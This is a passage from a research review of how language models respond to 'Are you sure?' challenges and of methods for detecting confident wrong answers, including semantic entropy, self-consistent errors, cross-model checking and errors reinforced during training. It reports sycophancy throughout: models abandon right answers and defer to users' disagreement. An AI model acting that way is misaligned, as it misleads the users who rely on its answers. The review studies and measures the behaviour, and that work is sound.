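As a control, Gemini answered 500 of the questions nine more times without any challenge, and its accuracy moved by less than 3 points. The length of the conversation alone therefore does not explain the decline. The models could reply only with a letter, so they could not reason in writing. A variant let Claude 3.5 Haiku do so and used five follow-ups that each reworded the question. Its accuracy still fell from 80.4% to 50.0% when the follow-ups began with "You are wrong".

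He and colleagues describe this process with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each answer is either right or wrong. At each turn, a right answer becomes wrong with probability *l* and a wrong answer becomes right with probability *r*. If accuracy is *a*, the next accuracy is:

a(1 − l) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy stops changing when losses equal repairs, that is, when *al* = (1 − *a*)*r*. Solving for *a* gives:

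long-run accuracy = r / (l + r)

Suppose that each time a model is challenged, it changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 5% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy will approach 0.05/0.15, or 33%, wherever it starts. After one challenge, accuracy falls to 56% if it started at 60%, but rises to 22% if it started at 20%. This explains why a challenge can appear to help on very hard questions. GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and gained about 2 points over the repeated turns. Switching between options at random would also raise accuracy from such a low starting point.

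For GPT-5.2 in the Certainty Robustness Benchmark, *l* was 72/133 and *r* was 6/67. If those rates stayed the same at every turn, its accuracy would fall towards 14%. Nobody has tested this, and the rates would probably change, because answers that survive one challenge are likely to be harder to change with the next.

The chain ignores such differences between answers. Over ten turns, it matched the observed accuracy fairly closely, usually to within 4 points in the examples that He and colleagues highlight. Its long-run predictions go well beyond the data, however. When Gemini was asked "Are you sure?", the chain predicted a long-run accuracy of 25.8%, but the observed accuracy never fell below 36.4%. If some right answers never change, accuracy will level off sooner than the chain predicts.

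### What newer models do

The most recent models also differ widely in how they respond to pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In the main test, the models judged whether the action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable, so the test measured changes of verdict, not factual errors.

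Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation once with the user's line of pushback and once without it, then subtracted the rate of changed answers without pushback from the rate with it. This control matters because models sometimes change an answer without any pressure. In some of the arithmetic tests they also ran, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time, and counting every flip would attribute all of those changes to the user's pushback.

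One experiment compared two kinds of pushback, in which the user either disputed the model's verdict or stated the opposite opinion. A fairly confident opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict by 38 points, but a mild dispute raised it by only 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opinion added 3 points and the dispute 15. Claude Opus 5's rate barely changed with either. Across the ten models in this comparison, which left out GPT-6 Astra, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback had almost no correlation.

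On the arithmetic questions, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without writing out any calculation. Both would count as changing their answers under pressure. Huang and Zhang did not test trivia questions, where a model has no calculation to repeat.

### Deference, uncertainty or wording

A model may change its answer because it was unsure, because it defers to the user, or because a particular phrase prompts a change. "Are you sure?" would be a good detector only if models changed their answers because they were unsure.

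Uncertainty plays a part. Every model in the FlipFlop experiment changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times before the challenge. The effect of a mild dispute was on average about 37 points larger for stories where at least four verdicts differed from the majority than for stories where all 21 agreed. But unanimous verdicts also changed. For the three models most affected by a stated opinion, stories with unanimous verdicts accounted for about half of the total effect, because there were so many of them.

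GPT-5.2's results also suggest that uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. Its stated confidence was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it still gave up 72 right answers after a simple question. When Tran's challenge supplied a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 30 right answers, and P(True) fell by an average of 0.85 in those cases. The model apparently switched to answers it rated as very unlikely to be true, which looks more like deference than a change of belief.

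Deference is also the most natural explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept its right answers when the user asked a question and abandoned most of them when the user declared them wrong. It fits GPT-5.2 badly, because that model lost fewer than half as many answers after the direct contradiction as after the question. The five wordings used by Laban and colleagues suggest that an expert's authority is not the main influence either:

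| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21% | 31% |
| "Are you sure?" | 25% | 36% |
| User claims a PhD in linguistics, disagrees and asks | 44% | 58% |
| User reports that a teacher called the answer wrong, and asks | 52% | 64% |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54% | 69% |

The last challenge had the largest effect, even though the user claimed no expertise, so disagreement seems to have mattered more than credentials. Stronger challenges did little to make the models more selective. They exposed more errors but increased false alarms by nearly as much, so the gap between the two columns stayed between 9 and 15 points.

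Details unrelated to the user's opinion can matter too. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before and after a model answers. SycEval's mildest objections name an answer only when they come beforehand. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the later ones, the share of replies that matched it rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. Part of the rise comes from the measure itself, since a model can match an unnamed answer only by chance, but SycEval had attributed the difference between its two conditions to timing alone.

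They also moved the instruction on how to format the reply from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, the share of right answers that the model abandoned rose by 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 8 for Qwen3-4B. The two instructions had slightly different wording, and both models are small. Even so, a ranking of models by how often they give in could depend on where the researcher puts the formatting instruction.

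The evidence fits a mixture of causes. Uncertainty affects which answers the model is most likely to change, while the wording of the challenge and the model's tendency to defer affect how many it changes. A changed answer is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator has already measured how often that model abandons correct answers after the same message.

Laban and colleagues suggest that training may create the habit. If users in the training conversations object mostly when the model is wrong, a model could learn that an objection calls for a new answer. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which challenges followed right and wrong answers equally often. The best version lost 3.8 points of accuracy when challenged, down from 9.5. With harsher challenges on the three hardest tasks, which the training had left out, it still lost 12.9 points, down from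 26.5.

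## Wrong answers that stay the same under questioning

When an answer changes after "Are you sure?", the challenge may have caused the change. Resampling avoids this by asking the original question several times in separate conversations, so neither an earlier answer nor a user's doubt can influence the model's output. If the model has not stored the fact, it should give different names or dates across samples, and a detector can use this variation as an error score.

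### Grouping ten answers by meaning

Comparing the samples word for word would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples by meaning. A language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and only answers that do so go into the same group. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the samples are spread across the groups:

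H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of samples in group c. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting the samples by their token probabilities worked about equally well.

Suppose we ask a model ten times who directed *The White Suit*. Sachin Kundalkar appears in six answers, another wrong director in three, and Lazar Ristovski, the right one, in one. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten different names would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If the same name appears in all ten answers, its share is 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

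The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so ten samples that all name Ristovski get the same score, 0, as ten that all name Kundalkar. No cut-off can separate the right answer from the wrong one. Taking a hundred samples would not help if they all named Kundalkar.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True). Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The year does not imply the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

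The method is meant only for errors that vary by chance, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations (Kim, Gal and colleagues use the word differently). Farquhar and colleagues argue that such errors were the main kind in the models they tested, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained detector that could in principle find other kinds too.

The method does much worse on questions that target common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers varied more than right ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 compared with 0.060, but the two ranges overlapped too much for the score to be useful.

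### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats with the same meaning in every sample. They take the model's main answer by greedy decoding, then draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong main answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples are equivalent to it.

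Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 80%. At a temperature of 1, it would repeat the error in all 15 samples only about 4% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises 80% to 94%. The model would then repeat the error in all 15 samples about 40% of the time. With some self-consistent errors, therefore, the model strongly favors the wrong answer but would sometimes give another at a higher temperature.

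Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. The counts alone do not show whether larger models keep the same errors or correct some and make new ones.

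Faulty reference answers could contribute to this pattern, but they are unlikely to explain most self-consistent errors. If the reference is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer appears to make a self-consistent error, and better models would give that answer more often. If faulty references explained most cases, two capable models should often have agreed on the same supposedly wrong answer. But Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

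To compare how hard the two kinds of error are to detect, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. The errors were all inconsistent in one set and all self-consistent in the other, and both sets had the same number of errors and of right answers. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. The probes, like Tran's, use the model's activations.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Qwen2.5-14B, inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
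|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy's poor performance follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected wrong answers that did not vary, while some right answers did. The right answers could therefore easily receive higher error scores than the wrong ones, which is how AUROC can fall below 0.5.

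The drop in the other scores is more informative, because they do not measure agreement between samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle detect when a model is consistently wrong, if the model gives its answer a low probability. In these tests, token probabilities helped a little with Llama and not at all with Qwen2.5-14B. P(True) was the best of the three untrained scores on TriviaQA's self-consistent errors for all four models tested, though it had no such lead on SciQ. Asking a model to judge its answer can evidently reveal something that repeating the original question does not.

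Tan and colleagues did not test cross-examination. It could expose a wrong answer that never varies, unless the model's follow-up answers are also false and consistent with it, as they were in some of the 2023 transcripts.

### Checking the answer with another model

Qwen's and Llama's errors overlap little, so asking a second model might help. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first estimated how much detection could improve using one model's samples alone. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the agreement between every pair of samples. The best existing resampling methods performed almost as well as this network, so a better formula for scoring the same samples would probably add little.

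They then drew ten answers from each of two models and measured how far one model's answers implied the other's. If one model gives Sydney as Australia's capital all ten times and the other gives Canberra all ten times, comparing them reveals a possible error that resampling either model alone would miss. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest average gain in AUROC was about 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Even a second model weaker than the first could improve detection.

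The amount of extra computation depends on the size of the second model. Checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times as much computation as resampling the smaller model. Xue and colleagues therefore consult the second model only when the first model's samples disagree moderately. The detector accepts the answer if the samples agree closely and rejects it if they disagree strongly.

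Under this rule, the second model still had to answer 43% of the TriviaQA questions to provide 70% of the gain, and 78.5% to provide 95% of it. The rule also misses self-consistent errors. If all ten samples named Kundalkar, the detector would accept the false answer without consulting the second model. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement does not guarantee a right answer. To catch these errors, the detector would have to check consistent answers too, which would give up much of the saving.

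Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, provide direct evidence for checking consistent answers against other models. They studied five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. Even when a model's own samples agreed, its wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than its right answers did.

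Tan and colleagues use a cheaper check in which the second model generates nothing. It reads the question and the first model's answer once, and a probe trained on its activations produces an error score. The detector combines this with the score from a probe on the first model:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen on separate questions with known answers. On TriviaQA's self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.85 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B. By the paper's count, methods that sample from both models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. But probes need labelled answers for training and access to activations, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

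*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that needs no labels. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the detector uses the probabilities that the second model assigns to the answer's tokens. If the second model gives "Kundalkar" a very low probability, the detector treats the answer as suspect, even if the first model always gives that answer.

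Much of the benefit may come from the second model having stored more of the right answers. Tan and colleagues tried four second models on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent SciQ errors, where the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a model of 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC to between 0.836 and 0.845, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was λ = 1, so the detector did not use Qwen2.5-7B's own activations. If the larger models have stored the right answers, a user who can run one could ask it the question instead.

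A second model also cannot expose an error that it shares with the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a separate comparison of 349 models, using a leaderboard whose questions usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

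These results are compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. Their figure covers all of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly, whereas the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also make agreement more likely, because they offer only a few wrong answers.

The choice of second model matters a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares repeated answers within four example pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In cases where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair, but only 2.1% for another.

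### Certain and wrong despite stored knowledge

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training text or from later training, but they tested neither explanation. A model can also confidently give a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

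They first asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six replies were right. Llama got all six right on 66% of the TriviaQA questions, none right on 31%, and some but not all right on the other 3%. They then asked the known questions again with a different instruction and only one worked example. The models got 4% to 6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% wrong on Natural Questions.

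In one case, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The content of the prompt made surprisingly little difference. Among TriviaQA questions it knew the answers to, Llama got 5.3% wrong with instructions to be truthful and 6.2% wrong with a story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test.

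To test whether the models had stored the right answers, Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the models' activations while they were answering. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most of the errors on known questions remained.

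The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions still counted as certain, but these were a small share of all answers. Mistral got about 5% of known TriviaQA questions wrong, and about 18% of those errors counted as certain by first-token probability, so certain errors occurred on fewer than 1% of the questions. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives nearly 4%.

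Any certainty threshold would let some errors through, so Simhi and colleagues tested whether these confident errors were just noise. They compared the confident errors made under different everyday phrasings of the prompt. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of errors from two phrasings overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The same questions therefore tended to produce confident errors even when the prompt changed.

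Resampling with one prompt may miss these errors, but changing the prompt can expose them because the model answered correctly under the original prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding rephrased questions to semantic entropy, which would make the method more like cross-examination. Rewording is unlikely to help with errors like those that persisted through Tran's repeated requests.

Rewording can also change right answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) measured inconsistency of over 50% between prompts on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT. They conclude that existing detectors detect consistency instead of correctness.

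### False statements reinforced during training

Training can also strengthen false statements that a model produced itself. Developers often train models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona while reasoning, retracts the claim, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Rewarding the right answer makes the whole response more likely, including the false claim.

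They trained six open models, from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, on TriviaQA and on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to a right answer and turned each into a four-option multiple-choice question that included the false statement. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded that reasoning. As a control, they did the same with false statements the models had made about questions left out of training. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

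| Dataset | Statements rewarded in training | Statements never trained on |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +4.01 | −0.13 |
| QuALITY | +5.66 | +0.47 |
| Average | +4.83 | +0.17 |

The increase appeared in all six models on both datasets. Retracting a false statement during the reasoning did not stop the model from learning it. On TriviaQA, the increase for retracted statements differed from the increase for the others by at most 0.18 points in any model.

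Training also made the models less likely to abstain. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often, on average, after the false statement had been rewarded. For statements that were never trained on, the rate showed no consistent change. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on grading that rewards lucky guesses, but here even rewarding a correct final answer can reinforce an error about something else.

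The effect was generally stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the training method may explain this, because it subtracts the average reward for a question from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If one of eight responses is right and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, its adjusted reward is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. If six are right, each correct response gets (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about 0.6. Training would therefore reinforce a false statement much more strongly in the only correct response to a hard question than in one of many correct responses to an easier one.

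The main measurements all come from multiple-choice questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model may pick a false statement from a list but not produce it unprompted. In a measurement closer to ordinary use, they found that the probability of generating the statements in response to the related question rose sharply after the training step. But they did not sample free answers repeatedly, so whether this training produces self-consistent errors remains untested.
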